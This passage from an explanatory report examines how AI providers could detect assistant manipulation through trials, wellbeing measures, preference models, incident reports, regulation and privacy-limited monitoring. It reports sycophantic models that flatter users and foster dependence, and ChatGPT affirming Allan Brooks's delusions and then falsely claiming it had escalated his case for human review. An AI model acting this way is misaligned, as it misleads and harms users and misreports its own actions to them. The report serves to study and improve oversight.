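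Over a year, the provider will also probably update the model several times. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of six months with a voice from the effect of a new model in month four. With a holdback group, the provider can give both groups each update at the same time, but the result is then an average over several models. It could instead keep one version unchanged for the study, but the results may then be out of date. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues ran experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT‑4o from November 2024. An update can also upset people, as the replacement of GPT‑4o did, and *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects of such disruptions may vary from person to person. The provider could also randomise the date of the update to separate this distress from the effects of long use.

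Spillover happens when the product affects people who don't have it. Suppose a man with the new voice stops phoning his brother, who is in the holdback group. Both may become lonelier, so the comparison shows little difference even though the voice has harmed two people. The provider can reduce this problem by randomly assigning the voice to whole households or towns, but people in the same town resemble one another, so the study needs more participants. With 500 participants per town and a correlation of only 0.01 between participants in the same town, it would need about six times as many people, or 9,400 per group.

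People in the holdback group can also get a similar voice from another company. If half of them do, and it has the same effect, the study will find only half the true difference.

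## Do measures of user wellbeing reveal manipulation?

Wellbeing measures can show that users are doing badly, but not that a system manipulated them, because people become unhappy for many other reasons. The measures can also miss successful manipulation, since someone whose beliefs or wishes an assistant has changed may sincerely report being content. The most useful measures come from asking people about a particular decision some time afterwards, ideally once they know how the assistant influenced it.

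### Six measures, from time spent to reflection

Engagement, or how much people use a product, is the easiest thing for a company to measure. The table ranks six measures, starting with the one closest to engagement.

| Measure | What it captures | How manipulation could leave it unchanged or raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How much people use the product | An assistant that makes people feel guilty about leaving raises it |
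| Approval signals | Whether a response pleased the user at once | Flattery raises them |
| Satisfaction surveys | Whether users like the product overall | Users may like an assistant that misled them and never find out |
| Validated scales | Loneliness, dependence or depression, using questions that researchers have tested on many people | A saver in the wrong fund may be no lonelier or sadder |
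| Later regret | Whether people wish they had acted differently | People who still hold a false belief see nothing to regret |
| Judgement on reflection | Whether people accept the influence once they know how it worked | People may defend a decision because they have already made it |

Some measures of user wellbeing can improve while others worsen. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal conflict with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated its responses 0.38 points higher and their likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher, so a company that looked only at these two measures would have chosen that model. But they were also more convinced they were in the right, by 1.06 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.51 points.

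Validated wellbeing scales are less closely tied to engagement, but they may not detect changes that matter. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models increased people's interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100 and their tendency to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool by 14.5 points. Standard questionnaires on social connection, depression and anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing showed no clear effect, so a provider using only those questionnaires would have missed both changes.

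People can also follow an assistant's advice without any lasting change in their wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was no different from the control group's. The advice was almost always safe. If it had steered people towards a slightly worse pension, their wellbeing scores would probably have been the same.

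### How users rated distorting conversations

The largest body of evidence on approval comes from the Anthropic study whose prevalence figures appear above. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 conversations rated by Claude users, who gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than that to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics.

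Timing may explain a little of this. The share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and distorting conversations became more common over the same period, so more of them date from months when approval was higher overall. But if they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards, this would add only about 0.9 percentage points to their approval rate. A company tracking only thumbs-up would have thought the year had gone well, even though distorting conversations had become more common.

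Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This suggests that regret can help identify problems that don't show up in immediate approval. However, the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

Approval stayed above average among users who appeared to have adopted a false belief. This is the more worrying result for detecting manipulation, because users who still believe a deception have no reason to complain.

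### What a preference model rewards

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which responses people prefer. If that model favours distorting responses, training may make them more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers used 360 artificial conversations, selected because they were likely to draw out disempowering responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each one according to whether it supported the distortion. The preference model then picked the best response from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering responses among its picks hardly changed as the batches grew, whereas it would have risen if the model favoured them. The preference model therefore neither encouraged these responses much nor reliably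 discouraged them.

It did score them higher in some cases. One user had a report due, hadn't eaten by 1 pm and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". A response that told the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes scored 0.838. Another gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user, and scored −0.139. A divorcing father asked what to do about his daughter, who was crying in her room over her homework. The more directive response scored 1.852, compared with 1.226 for one that told him he knew her best.

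Telling a tired, hungry person to have lunch seems harmless. People sometimes want somebody else to decide, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to others isn't harmful in itself. Anthropic also notes that users usually asked for these responses, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted them with little resistance. Users may therefore have rated the responses highly only because Claude did what they asked.

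The labels were also unreliable. Opus sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". The two sets of results show that neither users nor preference models can be relied on to penalise manipulation, though they don't show that either rewards it.

### When the influence changes the standard

When people say how satisfied they are, they compare how things are going with what they expect. As a simplification, suppose that satisfaction is a person's rating of how things are going minus the rating they expect, both out of 10. The divorced woman who talks to her bank's assistant every evening rates her control over her money at 7 and expects a 6, so her satisfaction is +1.

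Over several months, the assistant persuades her that managing money is a burden she is better off without. Her control falls to 4, but she now expects only 3, so her satisfaction is still +1 and a survey would find no change. She answers honestly, and a better questionnaire wouldn't help if it still asked only how satisfied she was. The assistant has changed both her situation and the standard she judges it by, and her answer reflects only the difference between them.

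The standard can also rise. Suppose her talks with her sister are as good as ever, at 7, but the assistant agrees with everything she says and she comes to expect an 8 from everyone. Her satisfaction with her sister then falls from +1 to −1.

The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found in their three-week trial gives some evidence of a rising standard. People hadn't come to feel significantly less understood by others, but the chatbot compared more favorably in the sycophantic group. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points out of 7 more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this difference statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take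 more effort to understand them.

Another possible explanation is that sycophantic advice had turned people against those they were in conflict with. The researchers tested this on 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after one conversation. The evidence for a changed standard is still indirect, because they randomised the chatbots but not the gap.

They also detected the change only because they asked about people's social lives and had a neutral group to compare against. If they had asked about the chatbot instead, the sycophantic version would have looked like a success. When another 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

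Measuring wellbeing requires someone to decide what standard to use. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise, and argues that people should define it for themselves. This protects users from having a company's idea of a good life imposed on them. But if an assistant has already changed what a user wants, the user's definition of wellbeing may just restate the assistant's standard.

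### Asking later, asking earlier and asking other people

A provider could ask people again after a break from the product. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes follow-ups days or weeks later for users who agree to them, along with tests of whether repeated conversations increase regret, entrench a belief or deepen reliance. A break helps if the changed standard fades without the assistant to maintain it, but not if the user still holds a false belief, such as the saver's belief that the fund has always done well.

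The length of the break matters too, because people may miss the product at first. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and they reported more sadness about parting than the others (65.6 versus 35.9 out of 100). If a provider asked these people the next day whether the product had been good for them, many would probably say yes.

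Asking people beforehand what they want gives the provider a standard that the assistant hasn't yet influenced. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they wanted when they needed advice. They valued emotional support and validation much more from people close to them than from AI. But in the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The survey and the trial involved different people, so a provider would need to ask the same users before and after they use the assistant.

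People can also change their minds for good reasons. A man who expected to hate talking to a machine may discover that it helps him to think. To distinguish this from manipulation, a provider could check whether users' liking for the AI changes along with their desire to use it. Someone who has discovered something worthwhile would usually like it at least as much as before, but Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of their participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern is a reason to investigate, though it could have causes other than manipulation. The check could also miss manipulation that people enjoy.

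Friends and relatives may still judge by the old standard. The sister might notice that the divorced woman no longer asks anyone else for advice. But people close to a user have their own interests. If an assistant honestly helps a woman leave a controlling husband, he may well report that it has changed her for the worse. A provider would learn more by asking relatives about things they can observe, such as how often the user phones, than by asking whether she is better off. It would also need the user's permission, and the people most under an assistant's influence might be the least likely to give it.

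None of these methods shows on its own whether an influence was legitimate. A more direct test is to tell people what the assistant did and ask whether they stand by their decision. For example, a researcher could tell savers that the assistant had instructions to promote the fund, show them the alternatives and let them switch without a penalty. If many more of them switched than in a group that received the same facts without talking to the assistant, the assistant probably influenced them in a way they rejected on reflection. The test works only when someone knows what the assistant was doing, so it suits experiments better than ordinary monitoring.

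### Inferring wellbeing from words, voice or the body

Surveys interrupt people and many users ignore them, so providers have a reason to estimate wellbeing automatically. Mitchell and colleagues describe attempts to replace questionnaires with models that estimate the answers from what a person writes. They support this research but warn that, without proper validation, the estimates are only weak approximations that apply in a particular context. Someone who never mentions feeling lonely may still be lonely, and signs of distress that researchers identified in Western populations may not apply elsewhere.

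A validated model would still have the problem of the changed standard. If the divorced woman is content with her loss of control, she will write like a contented person. She might also pick up the assistant's cheerful phrases, which would raise her score without any change in how she feels.

Voice and physiological signals seem harder to fake, but the studies described earlier showed that the evidence for reading even a momentary emotion from them is weak. Wellbeing is even harder to infer, because it depends on how someone's life goes over months. A calm voice or a slow pulse could mean that a person is thinking clearly, or that the assistant has talked them out of a justified worry.

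### Benchmarks and company commitments

Wellbeing benchmarks score a model's behavior to estimate whether the model is likely to be good for people. An early example is the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes as a starting point. The company Gloo directed the research.

ImpactBench, the much larger suite by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. When experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the automatic judge's in 83.3% of cases. Because the users were simulated, these scores don't measure anyone's wellbeing. The researchers also leave open when an attempt to keep someone engaged becomes manipulative.

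It is unclear whether any company publishes a measure of its users' wellbeing and uses it to decide whether to launch a model. After the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's personality could block a release, but its published scores for emotional reliance rate the model's responses, not users' wellbeing. To base a launch decision on wellbeing, a company would have to set a threshold in advance and then wait several weeks or months for the results.

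### When wellbeing falls without manipulation

Companies could also make the opposite mistake and treat every fall in wellbeing as a sign of manipulation. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, receiving personal advice lowered people's wellbeing for a while, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem instead of a hobby. Bad advice is unlikely to be the cause, because only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful and the researchers' filter replaced those before participants saw them.

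The subject of a conversation can have a similar effect over a longer period. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional or political topics for a month. The emotional group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people in a separate study who had only a single conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. People weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, but the comparison suggests that the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

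An honest assistant will sometimes make people unhappy. If a bank's assistant correctly tells a man of 60 that his savings won't last through his retirement, his wellbeing may fall for months. A rival assistant that hides the problem would get better wellbeing scores while he believed it. To find out which assistant manipulated him, an investigator would have to compare what each one told him with his actual savings.

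## Do flags and incident reports lead to action?

Flags and incident reports lead to action only if someone has the job of reading them and the authority to act on them. In the best-documented case, OpenAI had tools that could have detected the problem and the user reported it in detail, but he got no useful response. Manipulation is also harder to report than a drug reaction or a near miss between planes. Most new laws on reporting AI harm deal with deaths, disasters or suicide.

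### What happened to Allan Brooks

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted more than 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks was paranoid for about three weeks before he broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

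Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes ChatGPT encouraging Brooks to build a tractor beam and to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws.

Adler then ran ChatGPT's side of the conversation through classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT on emotional use and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of the messages tested showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

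These rates have no baseline. An assistant that helps somebody with a recipe also agrees with them most of the time, so the 85% means little without the rate in ordinary conversations. Adler also knew the outcome when he chose the transcript, so his analysis can't show how many harmless conversations the same classifiers would have flagged.

A long run of flags could still be a useful alarm. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of messages in ordinary conversations. If its flags were independent, it would flag at least 17 messages in only about one in 1.8 million 20-message stretches. Flags tend to cluster within a conversation, so false alarms would be much more common, but a run that lasts for weeks is far easier to tell from ordinary chat than a single flag is.

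Adler told Nolan that the signal from the classifiers was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses the classifiers on live conversations. It's therefore quite possible that the company never ran the tool that would have produced a warning about Brooks, so nobody there ignored one.

Once Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later said it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

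This was a second deception, and it may matter more for incident reporting, because a user who believes the report has gone through has no reason to send another. Adler mentions a different distressed user who thought he was messaging OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. He recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. That test would take few resources to run before release, in speech as well as text.

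Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a severe psychological impact and offering the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He replied that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for someone in trust and safety or the legal team. The next reply explained hallucination, language models' tendency to make things up, and suggested giving bad responses a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts attached, and again got no answer to the details.

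Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because its support team gets an enormous number of questions and many of the staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the model responds to distress, for instance by encouraging breaks in long sessions. Those changes to the model don't explain what happened to Brooks's emails.

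### From a flag to someone who can act

A flag helps only if it reaches a person or an automatic safeguard that can act in time. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user plans to harm others, it sends the conversation to "a small team" that knows its usage policies and can ban accounts, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. The team can also refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police.

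The team reading the chats may be much too small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Hiring more reviewers won't solve this on its own. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 people working full time. A company has to choose which flags people review, and it makes sense to start with threats to life. But an assistant that gradually talks someone out of their savings will then be a low priority, if it's flagged at all.

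Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people at OpenAI also read chats to improve the company's models, which is separate from safety review. A reader judging the quality of a response could easily come across a user in trouble, but that would help only if the reader had a way to pass the case on.

Human review doesn't guarantee action. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged violent chats by a user in Canada, and about a dozen employees discussed them, but the company didn't tell the police. The following February, the police identified the same user, an 18-year-old, as the suspect in a shooting that killed eight people and wounded at least 25, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The employees had to decide without knowing which of many violent conversations would lead to violence, and every mistaken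 referral sends the police to someone who has done nothing.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so it's unclear how many of the threats were real. OpenAI also plans to have ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, which would need no reviewer. Automatic action can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that alerts about at-risk teenagers didn't reach their parents.

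None of these responses suits manipulation very well, because the useful response is usually to change the product. The police can't help a woman whose bank's assistant has flattered her into depending on it, and banning her account would punish the victim. If the assistant puts the same pressure on 300 customers to buy the same fund, whoever writes its instructions should see all 300 flags together, because handling each flag as a problem with one user would hide the pattern.

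A company can be slow to act even on good evidence about its product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers from OpenAI and MIT suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. In March 2025, the month the researchers published their findings, executives were getting emails from users about strange conversations with ChatGPT. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is easy to add and easy to reverse, so it shouldn't need evidence as strong as withdrawing a model would.

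### Reports from outside the company

*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested OpenAI's online reporting form for users in the European Union. In September 2025, the group's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They then reported the 20 most harmful responses, one at a time. OpenAI answered one report within two weeks, and its reply didn't identify the report or promise any change.

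The test measured whether OpenAI replied, not whether it acted. OpenAI may have read all 20 reports, or grouped them because they came from one account on one day. But a user who hears nothing can't tell whether the report was ignored, and probably won't report again.

The form, like the thumbs-down button that OpenAI recommended to Brooks, is also designed for reporting single responses. That works when a response contains a dangerous diet plan, but Brooks was complaining about a month of encouragement, and many of the individual messages may have looked like ordinary enthusiasm.

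People can go to a regulator instead, but few do. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions or paranoia. A mother filed one of them after ChatGPT told her son to stop taking his medication. Roughly 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Seven complaints is very few by comparison, even if ChatGPT made only a small share of those users worse.

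Public incident databases depend mostly on the news, so someone who quietly lost money to a persuasive voice would not appear in them. *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), a record in the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, covers Musk's claims in a legal deposition that ChatGPT was linked to suicides. AI wrote the record's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. The record is useful for following a public dispute, but it should not be counted as another incident because it describes an accusation by the owner of a rival chatbot.

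### Why people seldom report manipulation

Someone manipulated by an assistant may be unable to notice the harm, identify its cause or say when it happened, whereas a patient who develops a rash after taking a new pill can see the rash, name the pill and give the date.

Users who are deceived may not know it, so they are less likely to report it than users who notice a clumsy attempt and ignore it. Complaints could therefore fall while an assistant becomes more harmful.

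People who do find out may find out late. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania that nearly killed him. It took him six months to feel ready to read the logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). If a provider deleted conversations after 30 days, a user who waited that long would have no logs to read unless he had saved a copy.

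Users may also have no single event to report. The divorced woman who talks to her bank's assistant every evening has lost confidence in her own judgement over six months. This didn't happen on any one day, so she can't complete a form that asks for the date and the offending message. If the assistant used voice, the words she remembers may have been harmless, and she would have to describe its tone.

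Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents and OpenAI disagree about the cause. His parents are suing the company. Their lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help from his family, and that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*. OpenAI says the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context, and that its response includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

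Both sides could be right about their facts, since someone can be in serious difficulty before they open a chatbot and still be harmed further by its replies. A court has months or years to decide whether the chatbot contributed to the harm, but a reporting scheme that required an answer before accepting a report would receive hardly any.

### What medicine and aviation did about it

Adverse drug reactions are easier to recognise than manipulation, yet a systematic review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% went unreported (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). At that rate, 60 reports would represent about 1,000 cases. The share of manipulation that goes unreported is unknown, but it is hard to see why it would be lower.

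Drug regulators accept this and use reports mainly to decide what to investigate. They also require drug companies to report reactions, rather than relying on patients alone. In the United States, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, even if it doesn't think the drug was responsible, and the doctor who told the company doesn't have to prove that it was.

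The FDA's rules for medical devices also cover some near misses. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report information that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. An equivalent rule for voice assistants might cover a case where the assistant invented an investment record and the customer happened to notice in time.

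Aviation went further in encouraging people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe a near miss or an error, and NASA removes the details that would identify them. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty.

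An AI company could copy this scheme for its own staff. Some testers thought the April 2025 update of GPT‑4o felt slightly off before any user complained, and a confidential report to somebody outside the product team would at least have left a record. The scheme wouldn't do much for users, who gain nothing from immunity because they have no licence to protect.

Collecting reports isn't enough in healthcare or transport. Stein and Dunlop (2024) write in *Safe beyond sale* that incident reporting in healthcare works best when paired with standard corrective actions. They add that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. The boards' investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, and they publish recommended changes.

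A flight recorder for an AI assistant would store the model version, the company's standing instructions, what the assistant remembered about the user, and any audio. Without these, an investigator couldn't rerun the conversation to see whether the assistant puts the same pressure on other people. Brooks had most of what an investigator would need because he had kept a million words of text. Users of a voice assistant or camera glasses would often have much less.

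### Who has to report what

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted on November 30 that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. The duties that exist come mostly from states, some of which are also using their general powers. In June 2026, PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reported that a group of states had subpoenaed OpenAI.

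The table compares those state duties with the ones in the EU and China.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority |
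| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, for developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| California's SB 243, for companion chatbots | No incident needed | Every year from July 1, 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention |
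| New York's companion law | No duty to report | None | None |
| China's December 2025 draft on human-like interactive AI | A launch, a major change, or reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | At each of these points | Provincial cyberspace authority |

The EU has the most direct rule on manipulation. Article 5 of the AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques since February 2, 2025, subject to a requirement of significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting someone's behaviour is the system's aim or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the distortion. The Act's introductory recitals include harm that accumulates over time and say that brain-machine interfaces could make such manipulation easier. Manipulation through voice or consumer brain devices can therefore fall under the ban, even when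 the harm builds slowly. But the ban doesn't require companies to look for manipulation or report it.

Those duties apply to providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, who must monitor them after sale under Article 72 and report serious incidents under Article 73. This class includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, but not ordinary chatbots. An assistant that infers a customer's anxiety from her tone of voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from her typed words would not be. A headset that read emotions from brain signals would probably be high-risk too, but one that detected only tiredness probably wouldn't, because the recitals exclude physical states such as fatigue.

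The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as emotion recognition. If they begin on that later date, they are still a year away.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. The voluntary Code of Practice sets the reporting deadlines. Developers who sign it agree to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15. This is the clearest reporting duty for psychological harm in the table, and it applies whether the model spoke or wrote, but it covers only serious harm that the developer learns about. The Code also lists harmful manipulation among the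 risks that developers must assess, but its definition mainly covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Meta, which makes the Neural Band, declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

SB 53 hardly covers manipulation. Its critical safety incidents are mostly deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and harm from catastrophic risks. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception counts only if a model deceives its own developer, rather than its users, to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

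SB 243 and the New York law are closer to everyday use. Both require companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind at least some users that they are talking to an AI. California's annual report will include how many times an operator referred users to crisis services. That number doesn't measure dependence or bad decisions, and it is hard to interpret even for suicide, because it can rise when more users are in danger or when the operator gets better at noticing them. The laws cover spoken companions, but California exempts a stand-alone voice-controlled speaker that doesn't sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke an emotional response. Neither law covers a brain sensor unless it is part of a companion.

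The Chinese draft has the broadest scope. It applies to services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people, and explicitly includes audio as well as text. It would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when these become extreme, and have a person take over if a user expresses an intention to die by suicide. It would also ban using "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions. To comply, providers would have to monitor users' moods closely, which would reduce users' privacy.

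Suppose a bank's voice assistant detects from a customer's voice that she is tired, speaks to her urgently and gets her to move her savings into an unsuitable fund. The EU's ban could apply if her loss was significant, and Article 73 might require a report if the assistant was built to read emotions and the authorities accepted her loss as serious harm to property. SB 53 wouldn't apply, and California and New York both exempt customer service bots from their companion laws. The Chinese draft would apply only if the assistant counted as a human-like companion. In most of these places, these rules wouldn't require the bank to tell anyone about the manipulation, even if it had noticed it.

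## What does each approach cost in privacy?

Monitoring after release usually intrudes on privacy more than testing before it, because it collects data from ordinary users, most of whom have come to no harm. Detecting slow harms intrudes the most, since a provider has to follow the same person for months. Providers can greatly reduce the intrusion, but most protections also make it harder to find rare harms, follow slow ones or help the people affected.

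### What each method has to collect

| Method | Data it needs | Whose data |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite with simulated users | Written or synthetic conversations | Nobody's, unless the scenarios come from real chats |
| Test with human participants | Conversations, recordings and decisions | Volunteers |
| Staged rollout | Outcomes with and without the new feature | Early users and a comparison group |
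| Telemetry | Conversations, or labels derived from them | Potentially every user |
| Wellbeing metrics | Repeated survey answers, linked to use of the product | The same people for months |
| Incident report | The full conversation, the model version, its memory and any audio | One user, and anyone they mentioned or recorded |

Tests intrude more on privacy as they become more realistic. OpenAI tested GPT‑Live partly on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and it reused real conversations with identifying details removed to test GPT‑5.5. Deleting names protects privacy reasonably well in text, but a recording still contains the speaker's voice.

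Testers can sometimes avoid reusing real conversations. In remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that to make Claude refuse less often, it looked at which topics people raised, then hired writers and used AI to produce new material on them. Testers could write manipulation scenarios the same way. The scenarios would cover realistic subjects but might lack the unexpected turns of real conversations.

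Telemetry can also work from a sample, which may be a tiny share of a large provider's conversations. But for the sample to be random, everyone's conversations have to be available for selection.

### Linking one person's conversations

Sharma and colleagues wanted to measure every form of disempowerment, but they write that "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts." Researchers under that restriction couldn't detect a slow harm like the one to the divorced woman who talks to her bank's assistant every evening.

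The restriction also protects her. One conversation might reveal that she is worried about money, while six months of them could reveal her debts, health, quarrels with her sister and divorce. If a provider links those conversations to see whether she is losing confidence in her own judgement, a dishonest employee, a thief or her former husband's lawyer might also get hold of the linked record.

Companies differ on whether to link a person's conversations over time. OpenAI linked them in its study of heavy voice users, using automatic labels. Linking is therefore technically possible, and whether to do it is largely a policy choice.

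A provider could compromise by keeping a few numbers per user each week, such as minutes of use and the number of flagged conversations, under a random code. A year of these numbers is far less revealing than a year of transcripts, though a record of a user's growing dependence on a chatbot is still sensitive. Keeping only these numbers also limits researchers to the questions they thought of at the start. If they learn about a new manipulative tactic in month ten, they can't check earlier conversations for it.

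The other option is to ask people before linking their data. In its interview studies, Anthropic may combine volunteers' answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and compare the answers of people who take part more than once. This is the fairest approach, but it misses everyone who declines.

### What voices, cameras and nerve signals give away

A voice recording can identify a speaker who never gives a name, and it carries clues about age, mood and health. Researchers have trained models to look for signs of depression and Parkinson's disease in speech, and even a wrong guess could hurt someone if an insurer or employer believed it. Software can disguise a voice, but it may also remove the tremor or hesitation a reviewer needs to judge whether the assistant took advantage of a tired customer.

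A provider could instead keep only the assistant's half of the conversation. The assistant's voice is synthetic, so the voice itself doesn't identify the user, although the assistant may repeat personal details. Reviewers could hear whether the assistant sounded urgent or hurt, but not what it was responding to.

Camera glasses record people who haven't agreed to it. The wearer can accept the provider's terms, but not on behalf of a friend across the table or strangers on a bus. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, which helps only if people notice it and know what it means. Bystanders can't easily ask for deletion either, because the provider doesn't know who they are. To identify them, it would have to run face recognition, which is more intrusive than the original recording.

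Checking for manipulation can lead a provider to keep more data about bystanders. In the earlier example of the unpaid bill, the picture an investigator needs may also show the wearer's husband, and the bill may be his. The glasses could store the label "bill visible" and delete the picture, but only if somebody had anticipated that bills would matter.

Neural data may reveal things that a person didn't choose to express. People can avoid telling a chatbot that they are frightened, but they can't choose which electrical activity an EEG headset picks up. Current consumer devices read emotions poorly, so this is mostly a future risk, but a company that keeps raw recordings could analyse them in ten years with better software. The wearer also can't change a leaked brain recording the way they could change a stolen password.

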